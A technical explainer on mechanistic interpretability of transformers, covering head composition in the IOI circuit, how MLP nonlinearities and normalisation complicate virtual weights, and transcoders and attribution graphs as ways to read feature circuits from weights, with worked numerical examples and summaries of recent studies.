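Merullo and colleagues found this pattern in the IOI circuit. Head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) is one of the circuit's name movers. In "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", four "inhibition" heads in layers 7 and 8 keep it from attending to "John", the repeated name. One component of head 8.6, an inhibition head, composes with head 9.9 far more than the other 63 do, at five standard deviations above the average. An earlier head that detects repeated tokens passes information to the inhibition heads through two components.

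They tested these channels by changing the weights and activations. The inhibition score is head 9.9's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Deleting the best-connected component from one inhibition head generally lowered this score by 7–14%, although it made little difference for head 7.3. The average score fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept only the best-connected component in each inhibition head, and to 0.04 when they kept only the component with the largest singular value. A head's strongest output is therefore not necessarily the one that matters to a particular later head.

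They also replaced the output of head 8.10 with multiples of one component's output direction. The multiple determined whether head 9.9 avoided the first name or the second, regardless of which name had been repeated. The channel therefore carries a name's position in the list rather than the name itself. Random heads and unrelated components didn't have this effect.

Changing where a head attends may not change the model's answer, so Merullo and colleagues patched the inhibition channel, which they had identified from the weights, between closely matched prompts. This removed 97.5% of the logit difference and switched the answer to the other name in 35% of cases. The channel did nearly as well as a direction trained specifically for this purpose, which reached 111.5% and 45.1% in an earlier study they cite.

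The same channel helps with longer lists, as in a task where the prompt lists several objects and then repeats all but one, and the model has to name the missing object. Setting three inhibition components to suitable values raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. The researchers chose these values using the position of the correct answer, so the result shows that the channel can direct the model's attention, but not that they had found a way to improve the model at the task.

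### Finding connections without running the model

Merullo and colleagues started from one known inhibition component and were able to pick out much of the IOI circuit from component scores alone. They then searched for unknown connections to head 9.9 and found the strongest from head 8.3. To learn what head 8.3 does, they had to run the model. After "I am reading the", it puts about 35% of its attention on an earlier noun that suits the verb, such as "book", but only about 5% on one that doesn't. Adding its output direction to the residual stream raised head 9.9's attention to the same tokens only from 9% to 12% on average, and not consistently. The weights therefore helped locate the connection, but its function is still uncertain.

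The method also missed an important kind of connection. Merullo and colleagues found no dominant component between a previous-token head and an induction head in GPT-2 Small. This makes sense if the channel must carry the identity of any token, which probably takes many dimensions, whereas a signal for "first name or second name" needs only one. The projection kernel, which adds up overlap across all directions, gives such pairs high scores.

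Yamagiwa and colleagues tested whether high-scoring pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small tend to contain heads with known roles, mostly from the IOI circuit. They ranked pairs by each measure and computed the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. A quarter of the heads had known roles, so a random ranking would score about 0.25. The projection kernel averaged 0.40 and the composition score 0.27, hardly better than chance. For V-composition alone, the projection kernel scored 0.29, while an older similarity measure scored 0.43. Heads without a known role may have real connections too, so these scores could understate how well all the measures work.

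Whole heads may also be the wrong unit of analysis. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model into simple parts and found that the parts in attention layers typically span several heads. Scoring each pair of heads would divide a connection between two such parts among many pairs.

### What depends on the text

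If we record an attention-only model's attention patterns on a text and then hold them fixed, the logits become a linear function of the tokens, apart from normalisation. The product of the matrices along each path then gives that path's exact contribution to the logits. But this doesn't explain the attention patterns themselves, which depend on the text through the softmax.

Suppose an induction head's weights give a matching position a score of 5 and every other position a score of 0. In the four-token example, the match gets

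$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 3} \approx 0.98$$

of the attention. With 1,000 other positions, it gets only

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 1000} \approx 0.13 .$$

The weights and the score are the same in both cases, but the head copies the right token about seven times as strongly in the short text. Scores from different queries aren't comparable either, because adding 10 to every score for one query leaves its attention weights unchanged. A score of 5 can be the highest for one query and the lowest for another.

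Many newer models don't have a single QK matrix for each head, because they use rotary position embeddings. These rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions, so the QK product is different for each distance between tokens. Merullo and colleagues couldn't compute their Q- and K-composition scores for such models. V-composition doesn't involve queries or keys, and they found a strong example of it in Pythia-160M, which uses rotary embeddings. The path in that example runs directly from one head to another, whereas a path through an MLP has no fixed matrix product, even with the attention patterns held fixed.

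## Why do nonlinearities stop features from composing by matrix multiplication?

We can compute a virtual weight between two attention heads once and use it for every text. We can't do this across an MLP, which is a problem for Riggs's hope of writing each new feature as a fixed weighted sum of earlier ones. Following some features through a single MLP shows why.

Suppose the MLP's input is a sum of features with strengths $c_j$ and directions $d_j$, and a later feature reads the MLP's output along the direction $r$. Leaving out biases and normalisation, the later feature receives

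$$r^{\top} W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma\Big(W_{\text{in}} \sum_j c_j d_j\Big).$$

Without the nonlinear function $\sigma$, we could split this into one term per feature:

$$\sum_j c_j\,\big(r^{\top} W_{\text{out}} W_{\text{in}}\, d_j\big).$$

The bracket contains only weights, so it would be a virtual weight like those in the last section. With $\sigma$ in place, we can only split the expression into neurons:

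$$\sum_n \big(r^{\top} w^{\text{out}}_n\big)\;\sigma\Big(\sum_j c_j\, w^{\text{in}}_n \cdot d_j\Big),$$

where $w^{\text{in}}_n$ is neuron $n$'s row of $W_{\text{in}}$ and $w^{\text{out}}_n$ its column of $W_{\text{out}}$. Each neuron adds up the contributions of all the active features before it applies $\sigma$, and a nonlinear function of a sum is generally not the sum of the functions. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2 - 1) = 1$, but $\mathrm{ReLU}(2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 2$. The effect of one feature therefore depends on what the others send to the same neurons.

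The residual stream also carries the earlier features past the MLP, and that path still has the fixed weight $r^{\top} d_j$. But the path can only pass on or mix existing features, so it leaves out anything the MLP computes.

### An acronym inside parentheses

Suppose a neuron responds to acronyms inside parentheses, such as "NATO" in "the alliance (NATO", by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + p - 1.5)$, where $a$ is the strength of an acronym feature and $p$ is the strength of an open parenthesis feature.

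| Acronym $a$ | Open parenthesis $p$ | $a + p - 1.5$ | Neuron's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When both features are active, ablating either one removes the whole activation of 0.5. The two effects add up to 1.0, twice the actual activation. If we start with neither feature active, adding either one alone has an effect of 0.

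No weighted sum of $a$ and $p$ fits all four rows. The first row requires a constant of 0, the second and third require both weights to be 0, and the prediction for the last row is then 0 instead of 0.5. If all four cases are equally common, the best fit is $0.25a + 0.25p - 0.125$, which is wrong by 0.125 in every row. A term for the pair, $0.5\,ap$, fits every row but fails at other feature strengths. An acronym feature with a strength of 2 activates the neuron even outside parentheses, while the pair term predicts 0.

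The effects of ablating two components separately can also add up to less than the effect of ablating both together. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2 Small's Greater-Than circuit. Ablating the layer 1 MLP lowers the logit difference by 0.374 and ablating the layer 2 MLP lowers it by 0.517, for a total of 0.891. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, probably because the layer 2 MLP partly compensates when only the layer 1 MLP is ablated.

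### What a gradient can and can't predict

When $a$ and $p$ are both 1, the neuron's slope with respect to each is 1. This slope correctly predicts that weakening the acronym feature to 0.8 lowers the activation from 0.5 to 0.3. The prediction stays exact until $a$ falls to 0.5, where the neuron switches off. Extending the slope to $a = 0$ predicts an activation of −0.5, but the actual activation is 0. For an acronym outside parentheses, both slopes are 0, so they don't show that an open parenthesis would switch the neuron on.

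The same holds for a whole MLP with ReLU. On any input, some neurons are on and the rest are off. If $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off, the slope between an early and a late feature is

$$r^{\top} W_{\text{out}}\, D\, W_{\text{in}}\, d_j .$$

This is a virtual weight again, and it is exact as long as no neuron switches on or off. But $n$ neurons can have up to $2^n$ on–off patterns, each with its own set of weights, and one MLP layer of GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons. Many models replace ReLU with a smooth function such as GELU, whose slope changes gradually instead of jumping.

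Given this limit, some methods make the model linear on one prompt at a time. Arora and colleagues freeze the attention weights, the normalisation scale and part of the activation function at their values on that prompt. Their models use SiLU, which computes $x$ times a sigmoid of $x$, and the frozen part is the sigmoid. In the acronym example, freezing the neuron in its "on" state splits the activation into 1 from the acronym, 1 from the parenthesis and −1.5 from the bias. These add up to exactly 0.5, but removing either feature would not lower the activation by 1.

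As with patching, the result may not hold on other prompts. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a Polish surname feature that activates some feature after the MLP on one input, although English surnames might activate that later feature too. To answer such questions from weights, the paper replaces the MLP with a transcoder, which is a wider, sparser layer.

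### Features spread over many neurons

The example used one neuron with two inputs, but Dunefsky and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder's features tend to be combinations of a very large number of neurons. The connection between two features may therefore run through hundreds of neurons, each with its own threshold and its own other inputs. The exact formula for such a connection is simple to write down but too complicated for anyone to interpret.

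*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) approaches this by measuring how much features interfere at each neuron. A crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, learns one set of features for several layers. The paper picks the feature that dominates a neuron, computes the neuron's output from that feature alone, and bounds the error by the total size of the other features' contributions. This works well if one feature is much stronger than the rest. In the acronym example, the two contributions are equal, and using only one gives an activation of 0 instead of 0.5, with an error bound of 1.

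Having many neurons can also make a connection more linear. If one neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, another computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$, and the later feature subtracts the second from the first, the result is exactly $z$. We therefore have to measure how nonlinear the connection between two features is, because we can't infer it from the shape of $\sigma$.

### Normalisation and attention

MLPs aren't the only obstacle. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which changes each vector $x$ in the residual stream before a component reads it:

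$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{s} \odot \gamma + \beta .$$

Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's coordinates, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. We can merge everything into the neighbouring weight matrices except the division by $s$, because $s$ differs from vector to vector.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the stream has two coordinates and normalisation divides by its length. If the stream is $(3, 0)$, a feature that reads the first coordinate gets 1. If a second feature adds 4 to the second coordinate, the stream becomes $(3, 4)$, its length is 5, and the first feature's reading falls to 0.6. The two features are perpendicular, so the virtual weight between them is 0, but the second still weakens the first. In a real model, nearly every component affects nearly every later one in this way.

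Researchers often estimate a head's direct effect on a logit by holding the final LayerNorm scale at its recorded value. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found that these estimates differed from the true direct effects in GPT-2 Small by 49% of the average effect's size. The approximation that Elhage and colleagues used to keep their equations simple can therefore be inaccurate.

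Baroni and colleagues then removed the obstacle by fine-tuning the model while replacing $s$ with a constant, one normalisation step at a time. The error in the estimates fell to 0. On text similar to GPT-2's training data, the loss rose by 0.03 in GPT-2 XL and by 0.08 to 0.10 in the three smaller GPT-2 models, although the XL version failed badly on a few unusual sequences. Fine-tuning changes the model slightly, so a circuit in the new model may not match one in the original. Baroni and colleagues also found that gradient estimates of patching got no better on IOI prompts, which suggests that most of the error in those estimates comes from other nonlinear steps.

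Attention is one such step. An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, so part of the score may exist only when one feature is active at the current token and another at the earlier one. Ablating either feature removes that whole part, as in the acronym example. The softmax also makes each token's share of the attention depend on the scores of all the others, as we saw with induction heads.

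### Replacing an MLP with a linear map

All of these steps could be nonlinear in principle but close to linear on real text. Balogh (2026) tested this for whole MLP layers in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*. For each layer, he fitted the linear map (with a constant) that best reproduced the MLP's outputs on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, then replaced the MLP with it and measured the model's perplexity.

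| Model | Layers tested | Smallest rise in perplexity | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | 8.6% | 118% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | 1.9% | 513% |

Replacing the MLP in most middle layers raises perplexity only slightly, but in Pythia-2.8B, replacing the first layer's MLP causes the largest rise and the model stops working. A small rise can also mean that the model hardly relies on that MLP. The errors accumulate across layers, and replacing 12 middle layers of GPT-2 Medium at once raised perplexity by 246% before any further training.

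The averages also hide the few tokens for which the nonlinearity matters a lot. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the linear map increased the loss by 0.003 or less on half the tokens, but by more than 0.45 on one token in twenty. Balogh tried to list the words that need the nonlinear computation, but the list didn't work even on other Wikipedia articles. The same word needs the computation in some contexts and not in others, as we would expect if the need depends on which features are active together.

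Even a perfect fit of this kind wouldn't let us read composition from the weights. The fitted map depends on the text used to fit it, and it differs from $W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$, the map we would get by deleting the nonlinear function.

### Learning the weighted sums directly

Another experiment used sparse autoencoders to extract features in Pythia-70M from the residual stream before each MLP and from the MLP's output. The researchers trained a matrix to predict the output features from the input features, and trained a small nonlinear network on the same task. For most features in the five layers they tested, the matrix did almost as well as the network.

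They then added a penalty on the matrix's entries so that each output feature would depend on only a few input features. One result in layer 1 was

$$c_{\text{out}} = 0.26\,c_{\text{former}} + 0.23\,c_{\text{old}} + 0.10\,c_{\text{young}} ,$$

and the output feature was indeed active on all three words, about half as strongly on "young" as on the others. Another was 0.68 times a feature for words like "said" minus 0.21 times a feature for such words shortly after a quotation. The output feature responds to "said" when there is no quotation before it.

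Riggs wanted formulas like these, but they are easy cases. A token can't be "former", "old" and "young" at the same time, so those three features rarely interact. In the second formula, one feature only subtracts from another, which a linear map can do. Neither formula has two features that produce an effect only in combination, as the acronym neuron does.

Rare features may also look more linear than they are. Suppose the acronym neuron has an activation of 0.5 on one token in a thousand and 0 on the rest. A formula that always predicts 0 has an average squared error of 0.00025, even though it is wrong every time the neuron is active. The worst fits in the experiment were for unusually strong features, many of which were active on a text's first few tokens, first full stop or first line break. This may be partly because errors on strong features count for more.

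The maps also show correlation rather than cause. A feature can get a weight because it tends to appear alongside the real cause, and the researchers didn't change any input features to check.

### Training features to have few connections

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, used the MLP itself instead of fitting a map to its behaviour. They trained one autoencoder on an MLP's input and one on its output, and computed the slope of each output feature $i$ with respect to each input feature $j$:

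$$J_{ij} = r_i^{\top} W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma'(z)\big)\,W_{\text{in}}\,d_j .$$

This is the earlier ReLU formula, with the ones and zeros in $D$ replaced by the slope of $\sigma$ at each neuron's input $z$. The Jacobian is the table of slopes of each output feature with respect to each input feature. Each autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest features for a token, so we compute $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ of these slopes instead of about a billion.

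With an ordinary pair of autoencoders, many of the slopes are large, so every output feature seems to depend on many inputs. Farnik and colleagues added the sum of the slopes' absolute values to the training loss, which greatly reduced the number of large slopes. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations only slightly less well, and their features were about as interpretable. The slopes were also much sparser in trained models than in copies with random weights, so the method seems to find structure the model learned.

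Even when the slope is small, a larger change in the input could have a large effect, as in the acronym example. To check, Farnik and colleagues varied one input feature over its range, kept the others fixed, and plotted one output feature. Of 10,000 such curves, 88% were straight lines, 10% were flat up to a threshold and straight after it, and 2% were neither. They also reduced input features by 1, a large change given the features' median strength of 2.5. In Pythia-410M, the slope almost exactly predicted how much the output feature changed for 97.7% of pairs. In most of the remaining cases, the slope was near zero but the output changed a lot, because the input had been just above a threshold.

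This is good evidence that a slope usually predicts the effect of changing one feature in one context. It is much weaker evidence for fixed weights, because the other features stayed the same. The product $ap$ would pass the test perfectly, since it is a straight line in $a$ for any fixed $p$, but its slope is $p$, which changes from text to text. The acronym neuron can also pass, because with $p$ held at 2 its activation is $a + 0.5$, a straight line for every possible strength of the acronym feature.

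The linearity is also partly a result of how the autoencoders were trained, since ordinary autoencoders gave fewer linear relationships. Farnik and colleagues studied one MLP layer at a time, in Pythia models, whose MLPs lack the extra multiplication that most recent models use.

### Do the effects of several features add up?

To find out whether features interact, we have to change several at once. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) removed random subsets of the 16 most active features at one token, using 384 subsets per prompt, and measured the effect on the model's behaviour, such as its preference for the correct verb. They then fitted a sum of 16 individual effects to some of the subsets and tested it on the others.

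Their score is the share of the activation's variance that the sum does not explain. For the acronym neuron, with all four cases equally likely, the error is 0.125 in each case, so the mean squared error is 0.0156. Dividing this by the activation's variance, 0.0469, gives a score of one third.

For real features, the median score was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, but it was often small. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the sum left only about 2% of the variation unexplained. When Ma and colleagues replaced the features with random directions spanning the same space, the sum left 12% unexplained, so the autoencoder's features interact less than random directions do.

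The main tests used later layers, such as layer 24 in Mistral-7B, where a change passes through fewer nonlinear steps before the output. In most comparisons, features from earlier layers interacted more. The individual effects were also measured separately on each prompt, so a good fit on one prompt doesn't mean the same effects hold on another.

Adding a term for each pair of features improved the predictions in all 18 main settings. These terms helped most when the researchers added 16 feature directions to Llama-3.1 8B in different combinations to change its answers to exam questions. In that setting, a sum of individual effects left 64% of the variation in new combinations unexplained, and including all 120 pairs reduced this to 39%.

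## Can a sparse replacement for the MLP make feature composition readable?

A transcoder is a wide, sparse layer trained to do the same job as an MLP, but its neurons are features. This means each nonlinear function applies to a single feature, so the connections between features can be linear, unlike those through an ordinary MLP.

### Training a transcoder

Dunefsky and colleagues define a transcoder by

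$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $x$ is the MLP's input and $z$ lists the strengths of the features. A sparse autoencoder has the same form, but it reconstructs its own input, while a transcoder predicts the MLP's output. Training minimises

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1 .$$

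As in a sparse autoencoder, the second term keeps the number of active features low.

Each feature has an encoder vector $e$, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector $d$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which it adds to the residual stream when active.

### A fixed weight between two features

Take a feature $t$ in a later layer. Before its ReLU, it computes $e_t \cdot x$ plus a constant, where $x$ is now the residual stream at that layer. The stream is a sum, so an earlier MLP with input $x'$ contributes $e_t \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x')$. If the transcoder for that MLP is accurate, we can substitute its output:

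$$e_t \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x') \;\approx\; e_t \cdot \sum_s z_s d_s \;=\; \sum_s z_s\,(e_t \cdot d_s).$$

Ignoring normalisation and constants, an earlier feature $s$ contributes $z_s\,(e_t \cdot d_s)$. The strength $z_s$ depends on the text. The dot product is a virtual weight, which depends only on the transcoders' weights and so is the same on every input.

This comes close to the formula that Riggs wanted, in which a new feature was 0.5 times an acronym feature plus 2.3 times an open parenthesis feature. Suppose the new feature's encoder vector is $(1, 2)$, and the decoder vectors are $(0.1, 0.2)$ for the acronym feature and $(0.3, 1)$ for the open parenthesis feature. The two virtual weights are

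$$1 \times 0.1 + 2 \times 0.2 = 0.5, \qquad 1 \times 0.3 + 2 \times 1 = 2.3 .$$

With the same strengths as before, 4 and 2, the total is $2 + 4.6 = 6.6$, and adding a constant of −5 gives the new feature an activation of 1.6. Without the parenthesis, the total is $2 - 5 = -3$, and without the acronym it is $4.6 - 5 = -0.4$, so the activation is 0 in both cases. The weights in the sum are fixed, but because a ReLU follows it, the new feature responds only when both the parenthesis and the acronym are present.

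If the earlier feature is at another token, the connecting head's OV matrix goes between the two vectors in the product, and the head's attention weight scales the result, as with other virtual weights.

We can also compare a feature's encoder vector with the embedding of every token to see which tokens activate it directly. For one feature in GPT-2 Small's first MLP, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames. Dunefsky and colleagues call this list a de-embedding.

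### Semicolons, surnames and years

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders for GPT-2 Small (roughly 120 million parameters), Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. For a given number of active features, replacing one MLP with a transcoder raised the model's loss no more than using a sparse autoencoder on that MLP's output. They had tuned the learning rate for transcoders, which may have put the autoencoders at a disadvantage. They also rated 50 features of each kind without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features.

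In a harder test, they tried to work out what a feature responds to by using activations and tracing circuits, without seeing any of the tokens. For feature 355 in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, the circuit led back to features for semicolons at the current token, a year one token earlier, a surname just before that, and "(" six tokens back. They guessed that the feature recognises semicolons in citations. When they looked at the text, the feature's strongest activations included the semicolon in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

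They also returned to the Greater-Than task and studied the layer 10 MLP, which is part of the circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found by hand. The transcoder features in that layer whose activations varied most across 100 prompts respond to years in a certain range and promote the years that follow.

Dunefsky and colleagues compared features with neurons by keeping only the most variable features or neurons in this layer and setting the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 units, the features performed better than the neurons. Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply, apparently because it promotes all years about equally. Leaving it out restored the features' advantage, but they decided to do this after seeing the result. Even then, the transcoder didn't recover the model's full performance.

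### Features that write to several layers

With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same information can pass through a long chain of similar features. When Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, analysed a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's country, they found a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. They shortened such chains with a cross-layer transcoder. Its features each read from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

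$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ lists the strengths of the features in layer $\ell'$, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output in layer $\ell$. All layers train together to minimise

$$\sum_{\ell}\|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_{\ell,\,i}\tanh\!\big(c\,\|d_i^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big),$$

where $y^{\ell}$ is the real MLP output and $d_i^{\ell}$ joins together all the decoder vectors of feature $i$. The constants $\lambda$ and $c$ set the strength and shape of the penalty on active features. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very strong feature costs little more than a moderately strong one.

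The Anthropic team trained cross-layer transcoders for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Errors build up when the transcoder replaces every MLP at once. In the 18-layer model, the full replacement's top prediction matched the original's only 50% of the time. This test was fairly demanding because it used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

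Training a transcoder also takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 H100 GPU-hours for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and about 3,800 for the 9-billion-parameter version. Once a transcoder exists, finding circuits takes much less. Hanna and colleagues' open-source library can trace a circuit from a single prompt in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

### Attribution graphs

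A replacement that is wrong half the time can't explain the original model's predictions. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct it for each prompt. They run the original model, record its attention patterns and normalisation scales, and hold both fixed in the replacement. They also add the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. The corrected replacement has exactly the same activations and logits as the original on that prompt.

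The only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds. Before its threshold, each feature is a sum of its inputs, and these form the edges of an attribution graph. An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $w_{s\to t}$ adds up every linear path between them, through the residual stream and any heads along the way. Because $w_{s\to t}$ includes the heads' attention, the edge between the same two features can be different on another prompt. We can add up the edges exactly, but each graph is valid for only one prompt.

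Besides features, the graph has nodes for the input tokens, the output logits, and the errors that the researchers added back. Error nodes have no incoming edges.

Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. It takes the absolute values of all the edges into a node and scales them to add up to 1. If $A$ is now the matrix of these shares, with rows for targets and columns for sources, the total influence along paths of every length is

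$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I .$$

For example, suppose the logit of ")" receives 6 from feature X and −2 from feature Y, so X's share is 0.75 by absolute value. If X receives 3 from the token "(" and 1 from an error node, the share of "(" in X's input is also 0.75. The influence of "(" on the logit through X is then $0.75 \times 0.75 \approx 0.56$. The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence on the logits, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

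The table shows the effect for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes still in the graph, rather than from errors or pruned nodes.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
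| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

### An acronym after an open parenthesis

*Circuit Tracing* includes a graph of a real case of an acronym inside parentheses. The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that promote D, A and G in the right positions, and these activate features that promote "DAG" as a whole. Other features activate when the text is in the middle of an acronym and raise the logit of "DAG" directly.

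Ameisen and colleagues simplified this graph by grouping similar features by hand. For example, they grouped three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, because only the word's first letter matters here. They then tested the simplified graph in the original model by reversing the sign of each group's activations. Reversing the features for a word weakened the features for its letter, as expected from the graph. The single feature for A in the middle position had only a minor effect on the answer until they set it to −5 times its original value.

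### How well interventions agree with the graphs

An attribution graph matches the original model's activations by construction, but the model may respond to a change differently than the graph predicts. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the 18-layer model's graphs and measured how much each later feature changed. The rank correlation between these effects and the influence in the graph was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

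They also made the same changes in the original model and the corrected replacement and compared how the activations responded. One layer later, the responses pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. Agreement became much worse over several layers. The sizes of the responses were especially unreliable, possibly because the replacement doesn't recalculate the normalisation scales.

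The effects of the interventions were also easier to predict than they might seem. The researchers held attention patterns fixed in the original model too, so they didn't test effects that work by changing attention. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another follows almost automatically from the vectors used to compute the edge. The researchers were therefore mainly testing whether that effect went on to change other features and the output as predicted.

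### Explaining attention with pairs of features

Freezing attention can hide the most important step. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the attribution graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction of "Sally". But it doesn't show that a head attended to "Sally" because the word before it was "Aunt", which is what makes this induction. Similarly, when Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traces its answer "B" to the letter in the list of options but leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct.

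Ameisen and colleagues propose explaining an attention score by pairs of features. If the residual stream is a sum of features at both tokens, the score splits into

$$x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{k,\,m} c_k\, c'_m\,\big(d_k^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_m\big),$$

with $c_k$ for the strengths at token $i$ and $c'_m$ for those at token $j$. Each pair has a fixed weight, so the formula again separates the text from the weights. For the second "Aunt" and the earlier "Sally", we would expect a large term from a feature for "the current token is Aunt" and another for "the previous token is Aunt". If their strengths are 2 and 3 and the weight is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score.

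The number of pairs grows quickly. With 100 active features at each token, one head has 10,000 pairs for every two tokens. If the behaviour is spread over several heads, no single head's pairs would explain it. The formula also requires features that describe the whole residual stream, which transcoders for the MLPs don't provide. According to Hanna and colleagues, Kamath and colleagues (2025) try to fill this gap with sparse autoencoders for attention or the residual stream.

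### Descriptions drawn from the weights

Because the virtual weights between transcoder features are the same on every prompt, we can also use them without an attribution graph. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, use them to describe features without a dataset or a language model to write the descriptions. Their method, WeightLens, starts with the earliest layer and takes three steps for each feature:

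1. Compare its encoder vector with the embedding of every token and keep the tokens with unusually high scores.
2. Find the earlier features with unusually large virtual weights to it, and add the tokens from their descriptions.
3. Run the model on each candidate token and keep only those that activate the feature.

Because of the third step, WeightLens still needs to run the model, but only on candidate tokens it found in the weights. It produced confirmed descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B.

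For features that respond to particular tokens, these descriptions did at least as well overall as ones based on activating text. They were generally clearer, and examples written to fit them activated the feature more reliably. But the features were more often active on text that the descriptions didn't cover. The main gap is features that depend on context. For example, an acronym feature that is active only inside parentheses would fail the third step, since the acronym alone wouldn't activate it. Descriptions based on activating text also tend to be poor for the features that WeightLens can't describe.

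### Why addition needs intermediate features

Virtual weights are easier to interpret when the task is narrow. Ameisen and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, using only features that were active on at least 10 of them. Most of the connections between these features made sense. For example, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 connects to features for sums that end in 5.

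These intermediate features are necessary because of the way a transcoder feature combines its inputs. Suppose a feature receives a separate contribution from each of the two numbers, and let $h(x, y)$ be its value before the threshold. Then for any numbers $x$, $y$, $z$ and $w$,

$$h(x, y) + h(z, w) = h(x, w) + h(z, y).$$

If a feature for "the sum is 5" is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, its pre-activation is above the threshold for both. Each number adds its own contribution to the pre-activation, so these two pre-activations have the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. The feature must therefore also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, and a single feature in one layer can't pick out exactly the pairs that add up to 5. The layer's features can instead recognise particular combinations, which a later layer can group by their result.

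The original model responds to interventions much as this account predicts. On 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a first number ending in 6 made Haiku answer 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. But suppressing the features for the 9 made it answer 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92.

### Training transcoders to have few connections

Outside narrow tasks, the virtual weights include many interference weights, which don't help explain the model's behaviour. An early experiment with Pythia-70M tried to remove unnecessary connections during training. It combined cross-layer transcoders with sparse autoencoders for the attention outputs, and gave each virtual weight a mask of 0 or 1. If $V$ is the matrix of virtual weights from one earlier set of features to a later one, and $M$ the matrix of masks, the later features have strengths

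$$\tilde{z}_{\text{later}} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\text{earlier}} (M \odot V)\,\tilde{z}_{\text{earlier}}\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the features' threshold function and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Two features are therefore either connected on every text or never connected. Jacobian sparse autoencoders, by contrast, only encourage small slopes on each text.

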